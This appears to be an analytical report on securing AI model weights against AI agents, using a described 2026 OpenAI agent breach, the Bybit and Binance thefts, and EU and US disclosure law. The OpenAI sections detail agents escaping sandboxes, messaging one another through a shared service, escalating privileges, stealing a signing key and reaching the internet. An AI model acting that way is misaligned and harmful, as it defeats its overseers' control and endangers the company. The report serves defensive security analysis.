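Other companies have adopted the method mainly for privacy. Apple is extending its Private Cloud Compute, which handles users' AI requests, to NVIDIA hardware in Google's cloud. The Canadian AI company Cohere launched a service in September that keeps customers' data unreadable even to Cohere. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere plans to publish the software for outside auditors to inspect. An Intel service checks the attestations, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing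 Primer*. Cohere's arrangement protects data rather than weights, but it comes closer to what a company would need to guard against its own agents, because it keeps the provider's staff out and an outside party does the checking.

*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing private inference. Anthropic has not announced that its 2025 design is in use, and the ten weight controls in its 2026 documents don't include it. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open system of this kind, describes Anthropic's paper as a high-level overview without an implementation that others could deploy. A forum post, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, estimates a chance of about 70 percent that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such systems by mid-2027.

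A common format for approved hardware might make adoption easier. The security company OPAQUE proposed one in September, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of attestations from real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

Anthropic also has to cover several kinds of chips, since it runs Claude on Amazon's and Google's own designs as well as NVIDIA's. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (elsiejang1) reports from an industry workshop that Google's chips did not yet support confidential computing in late 2025. Anthropic's separate loader lets it use such chips but requires trusting the cloud provider. If the company instead kept readable weights in storage for the unsupported chips, an agent with access to that storage could copy the model no matter how well the other servers were protected.

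## OpenAI's July 2026 breach and its separated research environments

Limited tokens, approval rules and encrypted weights rely on supporting systems, such as the service that issues the tokens and the store that keeps the keys. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI took over several such systems in the company's research environment. OpenAI has since rebuilt much of that environment and described the changes in posts between August and November.

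### What the agents reached

During OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, agents got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face in search of answers. On July 19, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and read 956 secrets from the cloud service where the company stores keys, tokens and similar secrets. An alert about unusual requests led OpenAI to start shutting down the tests that day.

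In its August technical report on the breach, OpenAI does not say whether the agents accessed any model weights or could have done so. It says the breach had no impact on "customer data, product functionality, or availability", a list that does not include weights.

Some details suggest that the agents' work did not lead them to the model weights. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the cluster supported the virtual machines where agents carry out their tasks, and a model's weights don't have to be on the machines that run its code. The agents were looking for test answers, and the largest download for which OpenAI gives a size was 731 megabytes, less than a thousandth the size of a one-terabyte model.

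OpenAI's account gives no indication that agents copied weights, but it doesn't rule out that they could have. OpenAI identifies only a few of the 956 secrets, including master keys for a software package service and credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring. The agents also obtained tokens for the service that manages identities and permissions in OpenAI's cloud. OpenAI has not published what those tokens permitted, but if one had broad rights, an agent could have used it to give itself access to a checkpoint store.

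An internal research model that OpenAI had never planned to release drove most of the breach. By July 23, OpenAI had shut down all known work with that model's family and "locked down" the weights. It also moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and began rekeying them, which normally means encrypting them again under new keys. These steps keep staff and automated jobs from running a misbehaving model, so they don't necessarily mean that OpenAI feared a theft, but the rekeying suggests that it no longer wanted to rely on the old keys.

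On July 29, OpenAI shut down another checkpoint from the same family, a little-used one it had missed at first. A company can't secure a model until it knows where all the copies are, which supports RAND's rule of keeping weights in a few centrally managed places.

### A shared service between isolated environments

OpenAI's June 2024 post *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* gives an overview of the architecture for training its leading models and the "measures designed to protect sensitive model weights". The technical report also describes how the company ran agents' code before the breach.

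Each training or test run had its own container, a closed-off software environment with tools such as a command line and a browser. OpenAI controlled the container's network access separately, and the rules varied by run. Some runs had no internet access, while others could fetch web pages through a cache that enforced central rules. Agents often needed to install software packages, so OpenAI let the containers get them from an internal service, which could download them from the internet.

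That service undid the isolation. Containers that couldn't contact each other could all contact the service, and agents used it to leave messages for one another. They also got it to send requests to the internet for them. If 100 sealed containers can all read from and write to one service, then

100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950

pairs of agents can exchange messages, however well OpenAI seals each container.

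In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service after heavy use by agents had crashed it. The company also removed a credential that many research jobs had shared and blocked a known flaw. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and by July 8 agents were again using the service to reach the internet. The repairs had fixed specific weaknesses but left a service with internet access connected to environments that should have had none. After the breach, OpenAI removed the service from the environment.

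The service also issued its own tokens, and the agents' ordinary credential was supposed to let them do little more than fetch packages. In June, agents exploited a flaw in the service to turn that credential into an administrator's. On July 13, agents stole the key the service used to sign its tokens. Revoking old tokens doesn't help against a stolen signing key, because whoever holds the key can make new ones. On July 19, agents running a different model found the stolen key among files the earlier agents had left behind, and used it to make themselves administrators again.

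A weight-handling environment with its own token issuer would have rejected all tokens signed with that key. But the agents also took over the machine the package service ran on, then the cluster, and then used credentials they found there to read the secrets service. If the signing key for the weight store had been among the 956 secrets, a separate issuer would have made little difference. The keys and administrator credentials for weight storage therefore have to be kept where no research system can read them, even one with full administrator rights over its own cluster.

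### What each change separates

The table below lists the main changes in the order OpenAI announced them, with an assessment of what each separates agents from. "Indirectly" means the change makes it harder to reach the weights or to get a copy out, but doesn't change who may read them.

| Announced | Change | From the internet | From other internal systems | From weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
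| August 7 | Isolated testing, with limited networks and tools | Yes | Yes | Indirectly |
| August 7 | Stronger protection and encryption of weights | No | No | Yes |
| August 18 | Stronger sandboxes for untrusted code | Partly | Yes | Indirectly |
| August 18 | Fewer shared services | Yes | Yes | Indirectly |
| August 18 | Fewer standing privileges | No | Yes | Only if the privileges covered weights |
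| August 26 | Tighter access to weights | No | No | Yes |
| August 26 | Two independent layers of network isolation | Yes | Yes | Indirectly |
| October 23 | Offline training | Yes | No | Indirectly |
| November 18 | Central halting of jobs | No | No | No, but it shortens the time an agent has |

### August: stronger sandboxes and fewer privileges

The first changes concerned Astra, a model then in development. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest level on the company's scale of cyber capability. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI introduced stricter controls for its more capable models, including isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and "enhanced model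 weight protections and encryption". It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes the stronger sandboxes that OpenAI had begun to require for code that a model writes and for software that a model's output could compromise. For example, a program that grades an agent's work has to open the files the agent produces, and a malicious file could take over the grader, which may have access that the agent lacks.

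OpenAI also designed the new network controls so that taking over one job or supporting service doesn't give an agent access to the internet or other internal networks. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, which should make a compromised account less useful. Some of those privileges may have covered checkpoints, but OpenAI does not mention weights in this post. The strictest rules applied to Astra and all cybersecurity work, and many Astra jobs were still on hold until OpenAI could move them to the new environments.

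According to the technical report of August 26, high-risk code has to run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set around the cluster. Together, these controls limit which internal systems and outside addresses the code can contact. OpenAI also set out to stop jobs from changing their own network boundaries, because in July agents had used stolen credentials to create public entry points that may have exposed part of the research environment to the internet.

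OpenAI wants several independent controls for each security goal, and the word "independent" is important here. Suppose that each of two layers has a 5 percent chance of containing a gap that agents can find. If the gaps are unrelated, the chance that both layers fail is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025,

or 0.25 percent. If both layers also rely on a single service that agents have a 5 percent chance of taking over, the chance that they get through rises to about 5.2 percent, some 20 times as high. The numbers are invented, but they show why removing a shared service can do more than adding another layer.

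OpenAI now checks approved network connections for stolen data and unusual traffic volumes. It lists this under monitoring, and it may be the most useful of these changes for protecting weights. A volume check has a good chance of detecting a copy of the weights being sent out, unless the thief sends it slowly. Unlike an egress limit, it only helps if someone responds to the alert.

### What OpenAI says about access to weights

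Besides the quarantine of the research model, OpenAI's August posts contain two short statements about weights. On August 7, OpenAI mentioned "enhanced model weight protections and encryption", and on August 26 it listed "further controlling access to model weights" among the ways it is strengthening its research infrastructure. OpenAI explains neither measure, and none of the changes in the technical report's detailed plan specifically mentions weights.

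How much encryption helps depends on who can get the key. Cloud storage usually encrypts files and decrypts them automatically for anyone with permission to read them. This protects against someone who steals the disks, but an agent running under a researcher's role would still receive readable weights. Encryption stops that agent only if the key goes to something the agent can't use, such as the verified machine in Anthropic and Pattern Labs' design. OpenAI has not said which of these arrangements it uses.

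"Further controlling access" is just as open to interpretation. It could mean that fewer people can read the weights, that their permissions expire sooner, that a second person has to approve each request, or that no agent can get a credential for the weight store. Only the last of these measures would specifically target agents.

The stronger protection and encryption also may not cover every older model whose weights are worth stealing. OpenAI announced them for "higher-capability models and associated activities", which clearly includes Astra.

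OpenAI has a reasonable motive for withholding the details, because describing the controls could help a thief plan around them. Anthropic redacts parts of its reports for similar reasons. But a statement that no agent in the research environment holds a credential for weight storage would help a thief very little, and it would answer the main question the breach raised.

### September and October: offline training

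The August controls failed on September 20, when an agent that OpenAI was training on search tasks used a misconfigured service that translates internet names into addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article from 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI's monitors noticed within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and the company stopped the work after 2.5 hours. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models until October 1 and blocked the route in two independent layers.

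The agent had only limited internet access, and nothing suggests that it tried to send weights. The timing is still informative about how fast a company can respond, because the monitoring worked well and the job nevertheless ran for hours. By the earlier formula, a company that takes 2.5 hours to stop a theft of a 2-terabyte model has to keep the total outbound speed below

8 × (2 × 10¹²) / 9,000 ≈ 1.8 gigabits per second.

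A research environment that only needs to download packages can easily stay below that limit, but the limit would seriously restrict one that regularly moves checkpoints between data centers.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28) argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) with a leading model. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now. Producing the documentation could force a company to check its assumptions, though it wouldn't itself separate agents from anything. For weights, a useful safety case would state that no credential within the agents' reach can open the weight store, list the systems that claim depends on, and report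 what happened when someone tried to disprove it.

By October 23, OpenAI had moved the training of its leading models offline. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models after tightening its security controls. In an older post, *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, OpenAI had already proposed network isolation that lets AI systems work offline.

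According to 日本時事新聞, the isolation has three layers. A sandbox restricts what the model may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the computer underneath, and a network and cloud boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. The outer boundary keeps a stolen copy of the weights from leaving over the internet, but an agent inside it could still move the copy to another machine in the cluster. The virtual machine does more to keep the agent away from the weights. The training system needs the current weights, but the company can run the agent's code on other machines that have no route to the training chips or the checkpoint store.

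### What OpenAI's own agents found

OpenAI tests these boundaries by having groups of its strongest models attack them. *Securing our frontier model training environment* sorts the models' findings into three categories: escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. These failures are much like those in July, but they occurred in an environment that OpenAI had strengthened to prevent them. OpenAI resumed training with stronger defenses after these tests, which it continues to run.

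It is a good sign that the company used so much computing power to look for such gaps and published the kinds it found. The findings also show that a company shouldn't rely much on any one layer. If a strong model can get out of a hardened virtual machine, the machine it reaches shouldn't hold any weights or credentials that give access to them.

The tests have limits. OpenAI's agents did not find the September gap before an agent in training used it. A test also shows only what today's models can do in the time they get, and OpenAI will later use the same environment to train a stronger model. This is a reason to repeat the tests with each new model, as OpenAI does. Even then, the model in training may find a gap that its predecessors missed.

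The three groups of findings concern getting out of a sandbox, onto the internet or into contact with other agents. A company could test access to weights just as directly by putting a decoy checkpoint in the real store and giving the attacking agents the goal of reading it. Any read would be a clear failure, even if the file never left the company's systems. OpenAI already plans decoys that raise an alert when an agent touches them, so a decoy checkpoint would be a small addition. It should have the same permissions as the real checkpoints, because if it were easier to reach, the test would show little about whether agents could read the real ones.

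### Stopping every job from one place

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, if monitors detect that a model has crossed the boundaries and reached the internet, they alert the security team and the job stops automatically. This is a clear improvement on August, when OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and gave the people on duty another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm.

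OpenAI also built a central system called the Control Room, which can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the servers that run the models, so it works even if the researcher who wrote the job didn't include a way to stop it. According to 日本時事新聞, the delay exists because the servers temporarily store the result of the check that permits a model to run. Each stored result works much like a token that lasts 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

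At 10 gigabits per second, an agent could copy about 44 gigabytes in 35 seconds, or roughly 2 percent of a 2-terabyte model. That would be a small loss, but the 35 seconds start only when a person or an automated system gives the order. If the monitors first take 15 minutes to detect a problem, as they may have in September, the agent has as much time as a 15-minute token would give it, enough to copy a one-terabyte model.

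Stopping a model's output may also not stop a theft, because an agent copies a file by starting a program, and that program can keep running after the model stops generating text. An order to halt an agent should therefore also shut down its sandbox and revoke its credentials, and the storage system should cut off downloads already in progress.

If the Control Room fails, research jobs that use leading models stop producing output. This is the safer choice because an attacker can't get around the system by crashing it. But an outage can also halt a lot of research at once, which may tempt engineers to build a bypass.

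### Employees' agents work outside the isolation

The strict separation applies while OpenAI trains, tests and studies a model. Once a model passes a safety review, staff can use it for their ordinary work, for example through an internal version of ChatGPT. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and relies less on isolation from then on. Before staff get access, it tests how the model behaves, partly by replaying records of real work with Codex, its coding agent. Afterward, it monitors all use of its leading models, watching especially for attempts to send data out of the company.

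Employees who use Codex must also generally turn on Auto-Review, in which another model checks potentially dangerous actions before they go ahead. OpenAI ran this check on records from the July breach and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. But those agents were breaking into other systems, often while noting in their reasoning that they shouldn't. A reviewing model could easily miss an agent that reads a checkpoint with its user's valid permission.

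The agent in the earlier example, which investigates a low test score for a researcher, would belong to this stage. It works in the researcher's session, not in a training run, so offline training and hardened virtual machines would not block its access to the weights. Whether it could read the checkpoint store would depend on the researcher's permissions and on what OpenAI changed when it began "further controlling access to model weights".

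## The Bybit and Binance thefts as tests of multi-party approval

When a researcher's permissions allow access to a checkpoint store, a second person's approval may be the last check before a copy leaves it. Some of the best public evidence on how such approval fails comes from cryptocurrency exchanges, which trade and store digital coins for customers.

Cryptocurrency exchanges face a similar problem to AI companies. A wallet's private key is a long secret number, and whoever has it can sign a transaction that sends the wallet's coins anywhere. Exchanges therefore split their holdings between hot wallets, which stay online to pay out daily withdrawals, and cold wallets, whose keys stay offline. Several people usually have to approve a transfer out of a cold wallet. When these controls fail, investigators publish more than they do about most break-ins, because anyone can follow the stolen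 coins on a public ledger, and customers and police demand an explanation.

### Bybit: three approvals of a transaction nobody saw

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from a cold wallet at the exchange Bybit. The wallet was a program that moved coins only after several people had signed. An approval worked roughly like this:

1. An employee prepared a transfer in Safe{Wallet}, a web interface run by an outside supplier called Safe.
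2. Each approver read the details on the web page.
3. The approver's signing device signed the hash, or short fingerprint, of the transaction it received.
4. The wallet program checked that enough signatures matched the transaction, then carried it out.

According to NCC Group's *In depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*, a transaction needed at least three signers. The thieves altered the web interface and left that rule in place. The page showed the signers a routine internal transfer, while their devices received a transaction that gave the thieves control of the wallet.

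Each approver agreed to the description on the page but signed a hash of the actual transaction. The wallet program checked the signatures against that transaction and found them valid, but no part of the system compared the transaction with the description.

The thieves could change the page because they had got into Safe's cloud account. Safe investigated with the security company Mandiant and found that the thieves had taken over a developer's computer and stolen session tokens for the account. A session token shows that someone has already logged in, so the thieves didn't have to pass the second login check. Safe's tokens lasted up to 12 hours, but a shorter lifetime would probably have helped only a little, because malware on the developer's computer could have stolen each new token.

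The altered code acted only on selected wallets, including Bybit's, so Safe's other customers had no reason to report a problem. For the same reason, a security team that tests an approval page with its own harmless request could miss such a change.

The approvers could also have checked the transaction on their signing devices, but such devices often showed complex transactions as strings of letters and digits that few people can interpret. An approver in a hurry is likely to trust the readable page.

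Adding more approvers does little about this. Suppose each approver independently has a probability p of missing a bad request that the page displays correctly, and a probability q that the shared page is false. If a false page fools everyone, a bad request gets past k approvers with probability

q + (1 − q)pᵏ.

With p = 10 percent and q = 2 percent, the result is 3.0 percent for two approvers, 2.1 percent for three and 2.0 percent for ten. Adding approvers beyond the third barely lowers it. To lower it further, the company would need to make the page harder to falsify or give people another way to check it.

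*The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), published by the security company Trail of Bits on the day of the theft, makes a similar point. It describes a tested attack method that defeats an exchange's standard controls when the exchange relies on each in isolation, and it calls for signing systems with no network connection and several layers of transaction checks. The additional checks seem more important here because a disconnected device that signs an unreadable string would have approved the same transaction. A device that decoded the transaction itself could have exposed the fraud.

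### Binance: a signing service that obeyed the wrong caller

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the company's incident report, which traces the preparations back five months.

In June, an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a compromised developer tool. The engineer had been trying to install a popular AI coding tool, according to *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026). Binance noticed the infection and responded quickly and correctly by replacing the computer and changing the credentials, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer did and who the engineer's colleagues were. In September, they used a fake job interview to get malware onto another engineer's computer.

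According to Constantin, on October 20 the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs wallet transactions. Within four minutes, they emptied five hot wallets of 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP, then moved on to bitcoin and other coins.

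Binance's first statement, *Security Incident Update*, reported no evidence that any private key had leaked. If that is right, the signing service kept its keys secret throughout the theft. The attackers didn't need the keys, because the service used them on the attackers' behalf.

The Binance theft was a different failure from Bybit's. Neither Binance's statement nor Constantin's account mentions a person approving the withdrawals, and exchanges normally sign payments from hot wallets automatically. The theft therefore shows what can happen when an automated service acts on a valid credential alone, but it is little evidence of how carefully people approve requests.

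Within days, the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed the Binance theft on TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). The FBI had also blamed TraderTraitor for the Bybit theft. North Korea denies involvement in the Binance case. If the FBI is right, the attackers belong to roughly the class that RAND expects a company to stop only at SL4, one level above the minimum for stopping insiders.

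### What access the AI tool had

The attackers could use the tool from an ordinary engineer's computer, and it helped them take over the computers of people with more sensitive jobs. Neither Constantin nor Binance's first statement explains whether the tool could run commands on those computers, had its own credentials or passed along the engineer's. Neither account suggests that it could sign transactions, since the attackers still needed stolen credentials and a script nine days later.

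Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the tool was the only new element. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal lists the other steps as a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software, and says, "None of it required a model." Segal thinks the important change is that the victim had AI, whether or not the attacker did.

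Segal is probably right about the novelty. Thieves used all the other methods long before companies had AI agents, and ordinary controls address each of them. A narrower deployment permission, for example, might have kept the script away from the signing service without any AI-specific defense. But attackers have always tried to move between employees' computers, and an internal AI tool that many teams share may make this easier by giving them a ready-made connection. Segal is also outside the investigation and so can't establish how much the tool contributed.

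For an AI company, which computers the tool can act on matters more than how new it is. If an agent service can act on both a researcher's computer and a weight custodian's, someone who takes over the researcher's session may be able to reach the custodian's session through the service, even if the agent never has a credential for the weights. A company should therefore keep general-purpose agents off the computers that custodians use for weight operations and the devices they use to approve requests.

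The two thefts left some controls intact and defeated others:

| Exchange | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bybit | Offline signing keys | Held, since the thieves got signatures without taking the keys |
| Bybit | At least three approvers | Failed, because all of them relied on the same false page |
| Bybit | Login checks at the supplier | Failed against stolen session tokens |
| Binance | Replacing the infected computer in June | Held for that computer, but the attackers kept what they had learned |
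| Binance | Keys confined to a signing service | Held, as far as Binance found |
| Binance | The signing service's check on who was calling | Failed against stolen credentials |

An AI company would repeat Binance's mistake if it guarded the weight files well but let a trusted service export them for any caller with a valid token.

### An independent view of the exact action

In the earlier example, a researcher's agent wants to read a checkpoint and a colleague has to approve. Suppose the approval page runs in the research environment, where agents can change its code. The agent, or an outsider steering it, could make the page show one request while the weight store receives another:

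| Field | Page from the requester's tools | Display from the weight store |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Run the mathematics test | Copy the whole file |
| Model | The model under test | An unreleased model |
| Destination | None | A shared research folder |
| Data leaving the store | Two scores | 2 terabytes |
| Requester | The researcher | Agent 4821, acting for the researcher |

A colleague who sees only the middle column would reasonably approve the request. The colleague needs to see the right-hand column, which must be produced without the requester's tools.

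A weight store could arrange this in four steps:

1. The researcher or the agent submits a request, x, as a short list of fixed fields.
2. The store adds a number that it will never use again and sends x to each approver's separate device.
3. The device displays the fields in plain words. If the approver agrees and touches the device, it calculates H(x) and signs it.
4. The store calculates the hash again from the action it is about to perform. It goes ahead only if both approvers' signatures match.

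The last step stops an agent from changing the destination after approval. The one-time number stops the agent from reusing the approval for a later copy.

The approval device also has to reject any request that its display can't describe. Bybit's approvers signed away control of the wallet while believing that they were moving coins. The equivalent for weights is a change to the rules, such as adding an approved destination, naming a new approver or accepting a new loader for encrypted models. A device built only for copy requests should reject these changes instead of showing an unreadable string and an approval button. The company can handle rule changes through a separate, slower and more detailed review.

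Free text from the requester needs similar caution. For example, the reason a requester gives in Anthropic's two-person process describes an intention and can be false or incomplete. The device should show such text separately from the fields that the store has verified.

The same goes for AI-written summaries, which a company might use to condense requests for busy approvers, since models already help review code. If the model reads text from the requester, a planted instruction could make it describe a harmful request as routine. An AI reviewer can usefully add a warning, but it shouldn't replace or shorten the verified fields.

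If both approvers' devices run the same software, a tampered update could compromise both, creating the same shared weakness as Bybit's web page. For the most valuable models, the two devices could run separately written software, with different people responsible for the updates. This costs more, but the programs can be short because they only have to display a few fields and sign a hash.

The Binance case also calls for a rule for automated services. A company starting 500 new inference servers won't ask two people to approve each of the 500 copies of the weights, but they could approve the deployment once, specifying the model, the data center and the number of servers. The service that distributes the weights would then check every request against that approval and stop after 500 copies. A thief with the service's credential would also have to defeat the destination check to send a copy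 elsewhere.

### When an approver realizes something went wrong

An approver who notices a mistake can limit the damage only by reporting it. Segal points out that an employee who ran malware during a job interview has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to job hunting on a company laptop. Segal has no evidence that this happened at Binance, but recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish employees who make such reports.

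The same advice applies to weights. An approver who has just agreed to a suspicious copy may hope it was harmless, especially if a colleague's agent requested it. A promise is easy to make, and a cancel button on the approval device would let the approver stop the request before explaining anything.

Segal also suggests running unvetted code in a disposable virtual machine, never on a work computer. This advice may be even more useful for agents, because they install outside software far more often than people go to job interviews. The virtual machine protects a weight custodian's credentials only if it has no access to the custodian's files or sessions.

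### Coins move in minutes, weights take longer

The comparison with exchanges has limits, because copying a large model requires sending terabytes over a network, while a coin transfer is a short message. The size of that message barely depends on the amount, so one signature can move a billion dollars.

Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) reports that the unauthorized withdrawals continued for nearly four hours. The following table shows how much of a 2-terabyte model a thief could copy in the four minutes it took to empty the XRP wallets, and in four hours:

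| Connection speed | In four minutes | In four hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 300 gigabytes (15%) | The whole model |
| 1 gigabit per second | 30 gigabytes (1.5%) | 1.8 terabytes (90%) |
| 100 megabits per second | 3 gigabytes (0.15%) | 180 gigabytes (9%) |

A company that responds as slowly as Binance did would still lose the whole model over a fast connection, but it would lose less than a tenth of it if egress were limited to 100 megabits per second. That part may also be less useful to a thief than a tenth of a stolen sum of money, because a model with most of its layers missing doesn't work.

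An approval system can use the time a transfer takes. The store could send the first 20 gigabytes, pause, and ask an approver to confirm that they arrived at the right machine. Either approver could stop the transfer at any time before it finishes. An exchange can't stop a transaction once the network has accepted it.

In other respects, weights are harder to protect than coins. A company may never notice that its model was copied, because the original stays where it was, whereas the owner of stolen coins eventually finds out because they disappear from the wallet.

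Exchanges can also recover some of what they lose. Constantin reports that companies had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the Binance coins by November 3, about 45 percent of the total. US authorities later seized more than $1.2 billion, according to SecurityWeek's *FBI Says US Seized $1.2 Billion Worth of Cryptocurrency Stolen From Binance* (2026), though some of that may already have been frozen. Companies and authorities could do this because every coin's location can be traced and many thieves need an exchange to cash out. Nobody can freeze a copy of a model on a thief's own computers, and seizing one copy doesn't affect the others.

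An AI company can take longer to approve a transfer than an exchange can. An exchange has to pay withdrawals throughout the day, and customers leave if their money takes too long to arrive. An AI company copies a complete model to a new destination much less often and usually knows about it well in advance, so it can require a waiting period of several hours and a phone call between the approvers.

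## What laws require and what other AI companies disclose

Outsiders depend on what a company publishes to know how it protects its model weights, such as whether two people must approve each copy. For years, companies decided for themselves what to publish. The European Union and California now require the largest developers to describe how they protect weights, and New York will do so from January 1, 2027. None of these rules mention AI agents' credentials, though the European rules come close to doing so.

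### Europe's code counts models among the insiders

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe. It presumes that a model is in this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A company can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice or by showing compliance another way. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the code, whose drafters expected only about 5 to 15 companies to have these duties. New models have had to comply since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

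A company that signs the code has to name the attackers its security should stop. They must include insiders and outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Such outside groups are similar to the criminal groups in RAND's SL3. The code defines insider threats as hostile operations by "humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive resources. It also includes accidental leaks, which is useful because an agent may leave a checkpoint in a shared folder without any hostile purpose.

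For weights that the company has not released, the code's measures include the following:

- Keep a registry of every device and location that stores weights.
- Raise an alert when someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage.
- Encrypt weights in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only into temporary memory.
- Use confidential computing "as appropriate".
- Authorize "only required software and persons", and check these permissions at least every six months.
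- Review the software interfaces that have access to the weights, and limit how fast they can output data.
- Limit the number of people who can use less protected interfaces.
- Run models in sandboxes so that they can't copy themselves out.

The rule about "required software and persons" applies most directly to agents, because it makes a company authorize software as well as people. On a strict reading, letting an agent inherit a researcher's role breaks this rule, because the agent can then read weights without anyone having authorized it to.

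The other measures leave gaps. With a check every six months, the forgotten permission in the earlier example could last for months. An alert about unmanaged devices wouldn't go off when an agent copies a model to one of the company's own disks. Each person's agents don't count toward the limit on people, or toward RAND's caps. The code doesn't list two-person approval, short-lived tokens or a separate weight-handling environment. A company may replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and may phase the measures in as its models become more capable.

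The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is weaker than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Under the code, this exemption is decided separately for each version, so an early checkpoint may be exempt even if the finished model is not. The exemption is reasonable, since a thief would gain little from stealing a model weaker than one they could download for free.

Before a company puts a model on the European market, it must send the EU's AI Office a report describing all its security measures and how far they follow guidance such as RAND's study. The AI Office normally gets the report unredacted, but the public gets at most a summary without the details that would weaken security if published. A company doesn't have to send this report for a model it uses only internally, even though the code calls for security throughout development. The research model behind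 most of OpenAI's July breach was used only internally.

### California and New York ask for a description

California's law, SB 53, requires companies to describe their security but sets no minimum standard for it. The text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's archive of AI laws. The main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

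The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold so far, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It also interprets the law as covering any developer whose models are accessible in Illinois, wherever the developer is based. The threshold is ten times the European one, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the European presumption but not California's definition.

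Each of these companies must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it keeps "internal or external parties" from changing or transferring "unreleased model weights" without permission. The law doesn't define "unreleased", but the word would naturally cover weights that the company has never given out, even if customers can use the model through an online service. The framework must also describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms".

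An agent that copies weights with its user's credential might not fall under either of these clauses. The law doesn't specify whether an agent counts as an internal party, and if the credential permitted the read, the agent may not have circumvented any oversight. A careful company would discuss the case under both clauses, but the law doesn't clearly require it to.

The company must publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with its reasons. It must also publish a report with each new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it sends the state a confidential summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow.

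New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds and the same wording on weights as California's law. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed it in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026. The New York State Senate's current text, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), sets an effective date of January 1, 2027. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, whereas California requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. New York's wording could require more than a few general sentences about weights, although the state allows the same redactions.

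New York is also preparing to enforce the law. Its registration portal for large developers opened on November 10, and a week later the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

### Which thefts a company has to report

The European and American rules differ most in what they require after an agent has copied a model. Under the European code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including theft of the weights. In California and New York, stealing weights or accessing them without authorization counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The table applies the rules to four cases.

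| Event | EU code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent copies an unreleased model to a research disk | Five days, if this counts as a serious breach | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| The agent uploads the copy to an outsider | Five days | Probably no report | Probably no report |
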